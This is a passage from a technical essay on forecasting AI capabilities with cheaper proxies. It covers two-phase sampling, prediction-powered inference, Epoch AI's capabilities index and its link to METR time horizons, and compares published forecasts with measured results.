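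The company has to guess the correlation before it chooses the split. If the true correlation is 0.5, the standard error is 1.95, and the automated marks have helped very little. Below about 0.45, spending everything on experts would have been better. The loss is small, though, because 82% of the money still goes to experts. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is only 2.12. PNNL advises estimating the correlation from earlier studies or a pilot, then using the final data to check that the scheme was worthwhile.

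### The break-even price

To find when the scheme pays, put the best split into the variance formula. With a budget C, a target price c_T and a proxy price c_P, the lowest possible variance is

(S²/C) × [√((1 − r²) × c_T) + r × √c_P]²

Spending the whole budget on the target gives a variance of S² × c_T/C. The two-phase variance is smaller when

√(1 − r²) + r/√R < 1

and solving this for R gives the break-even rule:

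R > (1 + √(1 − r²))² / r²

PNNL gives the same rule in the form r² > 4R/(1 + R)². The rule requires the target to cost more than about 2.5 times as much as the proxy at a correlation of 0.9, and more than 9 times as much at 0.6.

The last three columns of the table give the cost of reaching a fixed precision with the best split, as a percentage of the cost of measuring only the target.

| Correlation | Break-even price ratio | Cost if the target is 10 times dearer | Cost if it is 100 times dearer | Cost if the proxy is free |
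|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.0 | 98% | 74% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 52% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 38% | 17% | 10% |

Even a free proxy with correlation r leaves 1 − r² of the original cost, so a proxy needs a correlation of at least 0.71 to halve the bill. The rule counts only the price of each measurement, so a company that first has to build an automated grader must spread the cost of building it over all the times it will use the grader.

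Ahmed and Bonham (1982), in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, applied the method to grassland in Colorado. Clipping and weighing the plants on a plot took ten times as long as judging their weight by eye, so at the wages of the time clipping cost $5 a plot and judging cost $0.50. For the five species in their data, the correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Ahmed and Bonham wanted to estimate the average weight of each species with a standard error of at most 10%. The cheapest plan was to judge 672 plots and clip 99 of them, for about $830. By their figures, clipping alone would have required 468 plots and cost $2,340.

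### Correcting machine predictions with a few true labels

In *prediction-powered inference*, a modern relative of two-phase sampling, the proxy is a machine-learning system's prediction of the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, assume that a researcher has predictions for a very large number of cases and true values, or labels, for a few others. The estimate of the target's average is

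(average prediction over the N unlabelled cases) − (average of prediction minus truth over the n labelled cases)

The labelled cases show how far the predictions are off on average, and the second term removes that bias. The estimate's variance is the variance of the prediction errors divided by n, plus the variance of the predictions divided by N. Since N is huge, most of it comes from the prediction errors. If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, the confidence intervals are valid however poor the predictions are, though poor predictions make them wide.

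Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on fully labeled data sets, hiding most of the labels. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with a computer-vision model's predictions and 449 without the predictions. For a question about protein structure, the method reduced the number of labels needed from 799 to 316. The reduction was much smaller for gene expression, from 900 to 764. In every application, an interval calculated by treating the predictions as true values did not contain the right answer.

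This formula is the two-phase estimate with the slope fixed at 1, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator. If the predictions vary as much as the true values do, their errors have a variance of 2(1 − r) × S², so when the correlation r is below 0.5, fixing the slope at 1 gives a worse estimate than ignoring the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions.

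In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) add prices to the problem, using a cheap "weak" rater and an expensive "strong" one to judge AI output. Their best fixed share of cases for the strong rater is the two-phase split, with the weak rater's mean squared error in place of the unexplained variance. They advise ignoring the weak rater once that error exceeds R/(R + 1) of the variance in the strong ratings, where R is the strong rater's price divided by the weak rater's. This assumes the evaluator pays for the weak ratings either way. If the evaluator can decline to buy them, the limit is stricter, at [(R − 1)/(R + 1)]² of the variance. At a price ratio of 9, the limit drops from 90% to 64%.

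Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also show that an evaluator can do better by sending more cases to the strong rater where the weak one is likely to be wrong. With this policy, they needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate, with the same error, how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. But both raters were AI models, and the strong rating was the majority of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the experiment tests the statistical method more than it tests replacing human judges. The researchers had also tuned the policy on comparisons between other models. When they instead learned the settings from the first 200 cases, the gain was smaller.

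### Cheaper tests of a single AI model

Two-phase sampling estimates an average over many cases, but a forecaster often wants to know how one new model would score on tests it hasn't taken. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) stud how cheaply this can be done. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is, which abilities it draws on, and how strong each model is in those abilities. Psychologists developed this approach, item response theory, for human exams.

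For a new model, the method picks questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that should most reduce the uncertainty about the model's scores on the target tasks. In each of 20 random splits, Krumdick and colleagues fitted the method to 55 models and tested it on the other 10. After 16 questions, its predictions for 112 tasks that the new model had not been run on were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. The error fell slowly with more questions and was still between 5 and 6 points after 128.

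GPT-4o costs 60 times as much to run on a question about faulty tables as on one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's expected benefit by the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it typically uses. To reach an error of 7 points, this method needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Simply picking the cheapest questions did not work well.

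The 112 tasks were new to the model under test, but the 55 other models had already answered all their questions. The method therefore saves money when testing another model on existing benchmarks, but it can't predict scores on a test that nobody has run. The splits were random, so the models under test were no newer than the rest and the experiment was not a backtest. The main results leave out models that write out long reasoning before they answer, although a preliminary analysis suggests that the method works for them too.

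Short tests might also stand in for long agent tasks, which are closer to what a time horizon measures. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, describes simple computer-generated tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on an adaptability test borrowed from developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which asks AI systems to fix real problems in software projects. One of the short tests takes about 10 steps and correlates strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds.

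Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary, report large error bars and want to test more models. The uncertainty depends heavily on the number of models. With ten, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99, and with six the lower end is 0.60. Picking the best of several proxies on the same few models also tends to exaggerate how well that proxy correlates with the target capability.

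Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run an expert's written solution through the model once instead of having the model attempt the task. At each token, they record which next tokens the model gave high probability. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of a solution, given the earlier steps. One of their statistics is whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. They combine ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 candidate proxies.

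They tested this on 18 models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, using solutions written by strong AI models instead of human experts. They fitted a combination of the proxies on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single proxy and 0.36 for a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary web text. The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, which makes them easier to rank than models of similar ability would be.

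The saving was far larger when Patel and colleagues used small models trained on each of 25 text collections to predict which collection would produce the best billion-parameter model. Their proxies ranked the collections as well as benchmark scores did, with about 10,000 times less computing. But the method needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which outsiders can rarely get for closed commercial models.

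### Money, waiting time and access

A cheap proxy can still be slow, and two-phase sampling saves money but not time. The company in the worked example pays for fewer expert marks but still can't finish its estimate until the last expert has reported. A 160-hour baseline takes four working weeks however much the evaluator pays, because each programmer has to do the whole task.

An easier measurement can save a forecaster time only if earlier cases have shown how it relates to the target. The indirect estimate of Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon was available before METR's measurement, but it saved no money because METR made the measurement anyway. In the job-training study, six quarters of data gave nearly the same answer as nine years, but only because researchers had already followed people at other sites for nine years. Someone has to wait to measure the target at least once, and later forecasts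 assume that its relationship to the easier measurement hasn't changed.

Access is a separate problem. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, notes that a cutting-edge evaluation may need human experts or a testing environment that outsiders can't use, and expects that a few expert solutions will always be easier to get. Other tests are too dangerous to run in full, such as letting an AI agent try to shut down a real power grid.

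In such cases n is zero, and the two-phase variance is infinite however many proxy measurements there are. The forecaster has to estimate the link between proxy and target from other tasks, as Patel and colleagues did when they fitted their ranking on four benchmarks and applied it to two more. They could check the result because they had the true scores for those two, which a forecaster without access to the target does not have.

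## Choosing and building the proxy

Any proxy for an AI capability involves a tradeoff between matching the target closely and limiting noise. A single benchmark is the quickest to obtain, but its score depends partly on the quirks of its questions. A general index averages out many of these quirks but includes abilities that the target doesn't need. A measure tailored to the target leaves those abilities out but usually relies on only a few tests.

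Averaging several benchmarks makes a proxy more accurate by raising its reliability. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and only what they share helps with prediction, their average has

reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which implies a reliability of 0.73 for one benchmark, 0.92 for the average of four and 0.96 for the average of ten. Suppose general ability correlates with the target at 0.85, ability in the target's field correlates with it at 0.90, and tests within the field correlate with one another at 0.79. The average of ten general benchmarks then correlates with the target at 0.85 × √0.96, or 0.83. One test from the field correlates with it at 0.80, and the average of two at 0.85. On these figures, the field-specific average is better than the general one only if it includes at least two good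 tests.

Epoch AI now publishes tailored versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a general ECI. To get an ECI for one of these fields, it needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. The scales match, so a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, even if its own general ECI is 155.

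### How the ECI works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the ECI. They assume that each AI model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function that METR also uses for time horizons. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

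The data are 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores, because the benchmarks are connected only through models tested on several of them. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to discourage extreme estimates.

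The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from about five times as many scores. The published ECI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

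Overlapping benchmarks let us compare models that have no test in common. The table uses Epoch AI's published scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54% | – | 112.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 126.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | – | 78% | 142.5 |

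Turning the formula round gives

ln[score / (1 − score)] = α × (C − D)

On GSM8K, the left-hand side, the log-odds of the score, is 0.16 for Mistral 7B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini. Subtracting them cancels the benchmark's difficulty, so GPT-4o mini is 2.15 units more capable if the slope is 1. On the competition problems, the log-odds are −2.59 for GPT-4o mini and 1.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of 3.85. Adding the two gaps puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 6.0 units above Mistral 7B.

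In practice the slopes differ, and scores from models that took both tests show by how much. If two such models are one unit of log-odds apart on the first test and 1.5 apart on the second, the second test is 1.5 times as steep. The gaps between the three models on Epoch AI's index are 14.1 and 16.4 points, so one unit of log-odds corresponds to about 6.5 index points on GSM8K and 4.3 on the steeper competition test.

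A comparison that relies on a single connecting model is fragile. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 90% on GSM8K and 1% on the competition problems. Using it as the connecting model instead of GPT-4o mini would put the other two models 7.9 units apart. Fitting all the scores together makes the result depend much less on any one model.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell how far a benchmark is beyond current models, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the results. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, and the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

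### Principal components

Principal component analysis is an older way to build an index. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, when the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the weights are equal, and the first component's share of the total variance is

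share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 12 benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, close to the 81% expected if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79. A large first component is therefore another way of saying that the benchmarks correlate strongly.

Earlier forecasts of AI performance used scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a method that replaces size with a few principal components of benchmark scores and uses them to predict performance on new tasks (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). This lets forecasters use public models from many developers instead of training a series of models for the purpose.

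The standard method needs a complete table. In Zhu's data, 421 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) had enough scores to be included, but only 96 had all twelve scores. The method also treats a rise from 90% to 95% as equal to one from 50% to 55%, which the ECI's curve does not. An advantage of principal components is that forecasters can also use the second and third if one number isn't enough.

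### Which proxy predicts time horizons best

Ho and colleagues compared their index with single benchmarks as predictors of METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. For the single benchmarks, they measured capability as the log-odds of the score.

| Proxy | R² | Share of original spread left |
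|---|---|---|
| General index | 0.85 | 39% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 | 50% |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 | 62% |
| FrontierMath, about 10 models | 0.97 | 17% |

The other 20 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data. R² was negative for some of the 18, including SWE-bench Verified, meaning the line predicted the held-out models worse than their average would have. The SWE-bench Verified result is surprising because the benchmark's software tasks resemble METR's more than science questions do.

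The figure for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is weak evidence that the benchmark is the best proxy. A 60:40 split of ten models leaves about four for the check. With four models, a proxy whose true R² is 0.72 would show a squared correlation of at least 0.97 about a tenth of the time. A forecaster who looks through 18 benchmarks with samples that small should expect one or two such results by luck. The six benchmarks that beat the index in the comparison each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did.

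The negative results may also be accidents of small samples. The index covers more models, probably over a wider range of ability, which tends to inflate its R². A fairer test would score the index and each benchmark on the same models. Even so, the index has a clear practical advantage because it gives a forecaster about twice as many systems to fit the link on.

### Whether one number is enough

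Benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across different fields, which suggests that a single number captures most of the differences between AI models. Ho and colleagues used each model's capability to predict its benchmark scores, and the average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks it combines, though the lowest was 0.46. Some of this correlation is automatic because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

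The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photo was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. Forecasts of performance on long software tasks that rely on a general index could therefore be consistently too low for one developer's models and too high for another's.

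Kearns questions what the common factor represents. In results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu's summary, adjusting each score for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. It predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than the principal-components method. A stand-in for size can still predict a target well, but it may fail if developers find ways to improve models without making them larger.

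For the newest models, whose sizes are mostly secret, Zhu used release date instead of size. Release date explains about half the variance in the main factor, so only the remaining half can add information to a forecast made directly from the time trend.

Zhu mainly investigated whether four benchmarks of economically useful work measure something that general benchmarks miss. The four include GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Zhu ran two tests on the 96 configurations with complete scores.

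The structural test counts the factors that stand out from chance. It compares each factor's eigenvalue, which measures the variance it explains, with what random data of the same size would produce. Only the first factor exceeded its threshold, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 against 1.79. The second had 0.91 against 1.57. By this test, the economic benchmarks don't form a separate factor.

In the predictive test, each economic benchmark is hidden in turn and predicted from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven gave an R² of 0.771 on held-out models, and a set of three factors gave 0.808. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance under the linear methods that predicted best. Under methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the plain average did better. Three factors also outperformed the plain average in predicting the eight other benchmarks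 overall, so the result isn't evidence of a special economic ability.

The two tests disagree because a factor can carry too little variance to stand out from random data and still improve predictions slightly. A forecaster should care more about the predictive result, but whether to use the extra factors depends on the size of the calibration set. Each factor adds another slope to estimate. For a link fitted by least squares to normally distributed data, the expected squared error on a new case is

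residual variance × (n + 1)(n − 2) / [n × (n − p − 2)]

where n is the number of calibration systems and p is the number of predictors. Suppose the residual variance is 0.229 with one predictor and 0.192 with three, as Zhu's figures imply. With 25 systems, the expected errors are 0.25 and 0.23, so three factors are slightly better. With 12 systems, they are 0.28 and 0.30, and the single number is better. The two are equal at about 15 systems. Since METR has measured horizons for only a few dozen models, a forecaster gives up little by using one index.

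### What a narrow proxy adds to a general one

A narrow test can look like an excellent proxy simply because better models do better on almost everything. Partial correlation is a way to check for this. It removes from both the narrow proxy and the target whatever a straight line in the general index can predict, and then correlates what is left. With P for the narrow proxy, T for the target and I for the index, it is

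partial correlation = (r_PT − r_PI × r_TI) / √[(1 − r_PI²) × (1 − r_TI²)]

Suppose a narrow proxy correlates at 0.80 with the target, and the index correlates at 0.85 with the proxy and 0.90 with the target. The partial correlation between the proxy and the target, controlling for the index, is then only 0.15, so a forecaster who already has the index would gain almost nothing from the proxy.

Dai and Fan (2026) give a real example in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They showed 205 language models rows of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated between commas, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Dai and Fan suggest that long tasks require a similar ability, because an agent has to keep track of a total that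 changes at every step and appears nowhere in the text.

Among 66 public benchmarks, counting capacity had its highest rank correlations with Balrog (a test based on games), WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems), and METR's time horizon. Controlling for the ECI removed most of the correlation with Balrog and WeirdML.

| Evaluation | Correlation with counting | Correlation after controlling for the ECI |
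|---|---|---|
| Balrog | 0.87 (16 models) | 0.07 (13 models) |
| WeirdML | 0.80 (49 models) | 0.30 (43 models) |
| METR time horizon | 0.78 (27 models) | 0.74 (24 models) |

Balrog and WeirdML correlate with the ECI at 0.85 and 0.95, so general capability explains most of the apparent link between counting and these two benchmarks. The relation between counting and the time horizon remained strong. It also held after a statistical correction for the number of benchmarks Dai and Fan screened, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

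It is less clear that adding counting capacity would improve a forecast. When Dai and Fan predicted each developer's horizons from those of the other developers, the ECI alone gave an R² of 0.81, and adding counting capacity raised it to 0.90. But when they repeatedly resampled the 24 models, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.24 to 0.30, so adding it could also make the predictions worse.

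Counting also seems unsuited to tracking progress over time. Across four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the target, time horizon, rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600 items. Such a narrow proxy might still help explain why two models from the same period differ.

Direct comparisons of tailored and general proxies are still rare. Zhu describes one by Wan and colleagues, who built benchmarks for particular occupations and tested how well these benchmarks predicted GDPval scores. They predicted the scores at least as well as general benchmarks in most comparisons, but the test covered only ten models.

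### Whether the scale needs equal steps

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but they can't establish this equality, because the size of the gap depends on the curve the index assumes. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 75% counts the same as one from 75% to 90%, whereas on a straight line the first rise would be two-thirds larger.

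Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.86. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one spacing over the other. Human intelligence tests have the same limitation, since psychologists set the distance between IQ scores by convention. Even if a scale measured success at benchmark questions perfectly, equal steps on it might not be equal steps in the ability the questions are meant to test.

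Forecasting requires only a stable relation between the index and the target. Equal steps on the index need not represent equal gains in true capability. If someone stretched the upper half of the ECI, a forecaster could adjust the function that maps ECI scores to the target and get the same predictions. Ranks alone are not enough, because a new record-holder ranks first whether its lead is small or large.

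The spacing of a proxy's scores matters more when a forecast goes beyond the calibration set. Suppose the horizon doubles with every 5 points of ECI, and a second index equals the square of the ECI divided by 150. Both indices rank models in the same order. If a straight line relating the logarithm of the horizon to the second index matches the true horizons at ECI 130 and 150, it is only 5% off at 140, an error too small to detect in METR's data. At 170, it gives a horizon 1.5 times too long. A forecaster with only the second index would have no warning of this error.

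The spacing also changes when Epoch AI adds data, because it fits all the scores together. OpenAI's o1 model at medium reasoning effort had an ECI of 140.8 in Epoch AI's earlier table of mathematics scores, but Dai and Fan list it at 142.7. At a slope of 0.2, this difference changes the predicted horizon by a factor of 1.3. A forecaster should therefore take the calibration scores and the new model's score from the same version of the index.

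*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing can matter. It uses a similar capability scale to estimate how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of quality. The scale depends on ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, and six of them showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But under two of three ways of handling measurement error, it lowered the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of the price by 0.40 and 0.51, compared with a main estimate of 0.51. A forecaster can run the same check on a time-horizon forecast by refitting the index without its most doubtful benchmarks and seeing how far the forecast moves.

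## Linking the proxy to the target: predictions of METR time horizons

A forecaster who has chosen an index still has to convert its points into hours. With the horizon in minutes and capability C on their own scale, the line that Ho and colleagues fitted for this purpose is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65. Multiplying by 3.69 gives 9.78, and subtracting 4.58 leaves 5.20, so the predicted time horizon is exp(5.20), or about 181 minutes. METR's figure at the time was 138 minutes. It rose to 214 when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and a correction in March brought it down to 203. The prediction from the index is closer to that latest figure than METR's first measurement was.

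Small errors in C matter because C is in the exponent. An error of 0.1 multiplies or divides the horizon by exp(0.369), or 1.45, so GPT-5 would have a horizon of 262 minutes with a capability of 2.75 and 125 minutes with 2.55. On the published ECI scale, 0.1 units is about 2.4 points. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 model a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and the horizon at the top of that interval is 1.6 times the horizon at the bottom. For the older o1-mini, the ratio is 2.2.

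Some models are also far from the line. The formula gives 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at 56, and 43 for Claude Opus 4, which METR put at 86. Part of the gap for Opus 4 may come from the settings, since Ho and colleagues scored a version with a limited reasoning budget. The formula is closer for o3 and xAI's Grok 4, giving 108 minutes for both, compared with METR's original figures of 94 and 109.

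Ho and colleagues fitted the line to a random 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. With a random split, most of the held-out models have both weaker and stronger models in the fitting set, so the check mainly tests interpolation. Forecasting a new record-holder requires extrapolating beyond the strongest model in that set.

### Forecasts and results

The 4.9-hour estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was one of three that Epoch AI made in December 2025. Mordi reported in Aigazine that the others were 3.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Dan (2025), in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News*, listed all three on 14 December, before METR published its results for any of the models. METR added Opus 4.5 to its page five days later, at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the other two in February.

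In February 2026, a forecaster posted on an online forum estimates of the METR time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster had added newer benchmarks to the ECI and fitted the link between ECI score and time horizon on eight recent models, giving the stronger ones more weight. In a poll of the forecaster's social-media followers, answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. The fitted link's prediction for Codex was in line with the poll, but its prediction for Opus was much longer than the poll average. The forecaster distrusted the Opus prediction and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

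Two forecasts followed for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) built an index from the scores that developers publish and fitted it to 14 models released since OpenAI's o1. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used AECI values read off a plot published by Anthropic, and also forecast the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.7. A sequel, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, added a forecast for that model.

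The last column of the table divides the forecast by METR's result, so a number below 1 means the forecast was too short.

| Forecast | Model and success rate | Forecast (hours) | METR's result (hours) and 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro, 50% | 4.9 | 3.7 (2.3–6.5) | 1.31 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5.2, 50% | 3.5 | 5.9 (3.2–14.4) | 0.60 |
| Epoch AI | Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | 2.6 | 4.9 (2.7–10.7) | 0.53 |
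| Poll | Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 7.9 | 12.0 (5.3–66) | 0.66 |
| Poll | GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | 8.7 | 5.8 (3.2–14.3) | 1.49 |
| Forum forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 8.7 | 12.0 (5.3–66) | 0.73 |
| Forum forecaster | GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | 8.25 | 5.8 (3.2–14.3) | 1.42 |
| Donahue | Mythos Preview, 50% | 16 | above 16 | – |
| Donahue | Mythos Preview, 80% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.87 |
| AECI | Mythos Preview, 50% | 40.3 | above 16 | – |
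| AECI | Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.77 |
| AECI | Claude Opus 4.7, 50% and 80% | 18.8 and 2.6 | none | – |
| AECI | Claude Opus 4.8, 50% and 80% | 20.0 and 2.8 | none | – |

The last two models have no result because METR's plot for this task suite ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026.

For the models released before Mythos, the table uses METR's revised figures, which Donahue lists. METR's software had penalised steep success curves. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that this penalty made every curve slightly too flat and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded METR's first figures on 20 February as 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR removed the penalty in March, which cut them to 12.0 and 5.8 hours.

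Epoch AI's three forecasts were off by a typical factor of 1.64 (the root mean square of the errors on a logarithmic scale). Without the index, simply predicting METR's previous record, 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for all three models would have been off by a factor of 1.70, so the index hardly improved the forecasts. Epoch AI also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of the three, while METR's 50% horizons put it last.

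The change of task suite explains part of this. Epoch AI made its forecasts when METR's results came from the old suite, and METR's figure for GPT-5 is now 1.47 times what it was then. Multiplying all three forecasts by 1.47 would bring those for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 to within about 25% of METR's results, but it would make the one for Gemini 3 Pro nearly double METR's result and, like any rescaling, would leave the models in the wrong order.

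### Benchmarks that developers choose to publish

Developers decide which benchmark scores to announce with a new model, and they have a reason to pick flattering ones. Suppose the index values implied by a model's scores on different benchmarks have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the better half of these scores, the model's average index value rises by about 4 points. At the illustrative slope of 0.2 doublings per point, this makes its predicted horizon about 1.7 times as long as it should be.

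If every developer had always published only the better half of its scores, all the calibration scores would also be about 4 points too high, and the link would account for the difference. The forecast goes wrong when a new model's scores are reported more or less selectively than those of the models in the calibration set.

Donahue's index uses 43 published scores for GPT-4o, 26 for Opus 4.6 and only 5 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Donahue also cites earlier research on 180 pairs of scores, in which developers' own figures averaged 1.13 percentage points higher than independent ones. That difference is small on any one benchmark, and it doesn't measure the effect of leaving benchmarks out.

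The forum forecaster suspected selective reporting because Anthropic had published a very high score for Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but none on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. OpenAI might have chosen its benchmarks for Codex selectively too. That could explain why the Codex forecast was too long, but not why the Opus 4.6 forecast was too short. METR measured that model's horizon at 12 hours, well above the reduced forecast of 8.7 hours.

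The forecaster also reduced the Opus forecast because of past errors. In the forecaster's fit, Anthropic's models had done slightly worse on METR's tasks than their index scores predicted, and several of OpenAI's had done better. Both patterns reversed with the next two models. In Ho and colleagues' fit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 had also done better than predicted. Adjusting for the developer is justified only if a pattern appears across several versions of the index, and eight models are too few to establish one.

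### An index that moves

Refitting an index with a new model's scores can reverse the order of two forecasts. Shortly after the forum forecast, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks, including the two that separated Opus 4.6 from Codex. Donahue lists it at 76.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro. When the forecaster refitted the index with these scores, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro rose.

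Opus 4.6 had a score only on the first of these benchmarks and Codex only on the second, so Opus fell relative to Codex. This put Codex slightly ahead, even though neither model had a new score and there were no new METR horizons. METR's results matched the original order, with Opus ahead. The comparison was fragile because the two models shared only one benchmark in the fit, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which they scored 63% and 65% with the same supporting software.

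The AECI also changed with the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic calculated that model's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used before, and the values for older models changed slightly. Refitting the link to the revised values lowered both 50% forecasts by more than 15%, from 18.8 hours to 15.4 for Opus 4.7 and from 40.3 to 33.8 for Mythos Preview.

An earlier version of the AECI also had its scale fixed to the wrong model. Epoch AI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points, but Anthropic had assigned that value to the October version, which has the same name. Ho and colleagues put the two models 0.16 units apart, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in the horizon under their formula. Anthropic corrected the scale when it released Opus 4.7. A forecaster who fitted the link to one version of the plot and took the new model's score from the other could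 have been wrong by about that factor.

### The version tested and the end of the task suite

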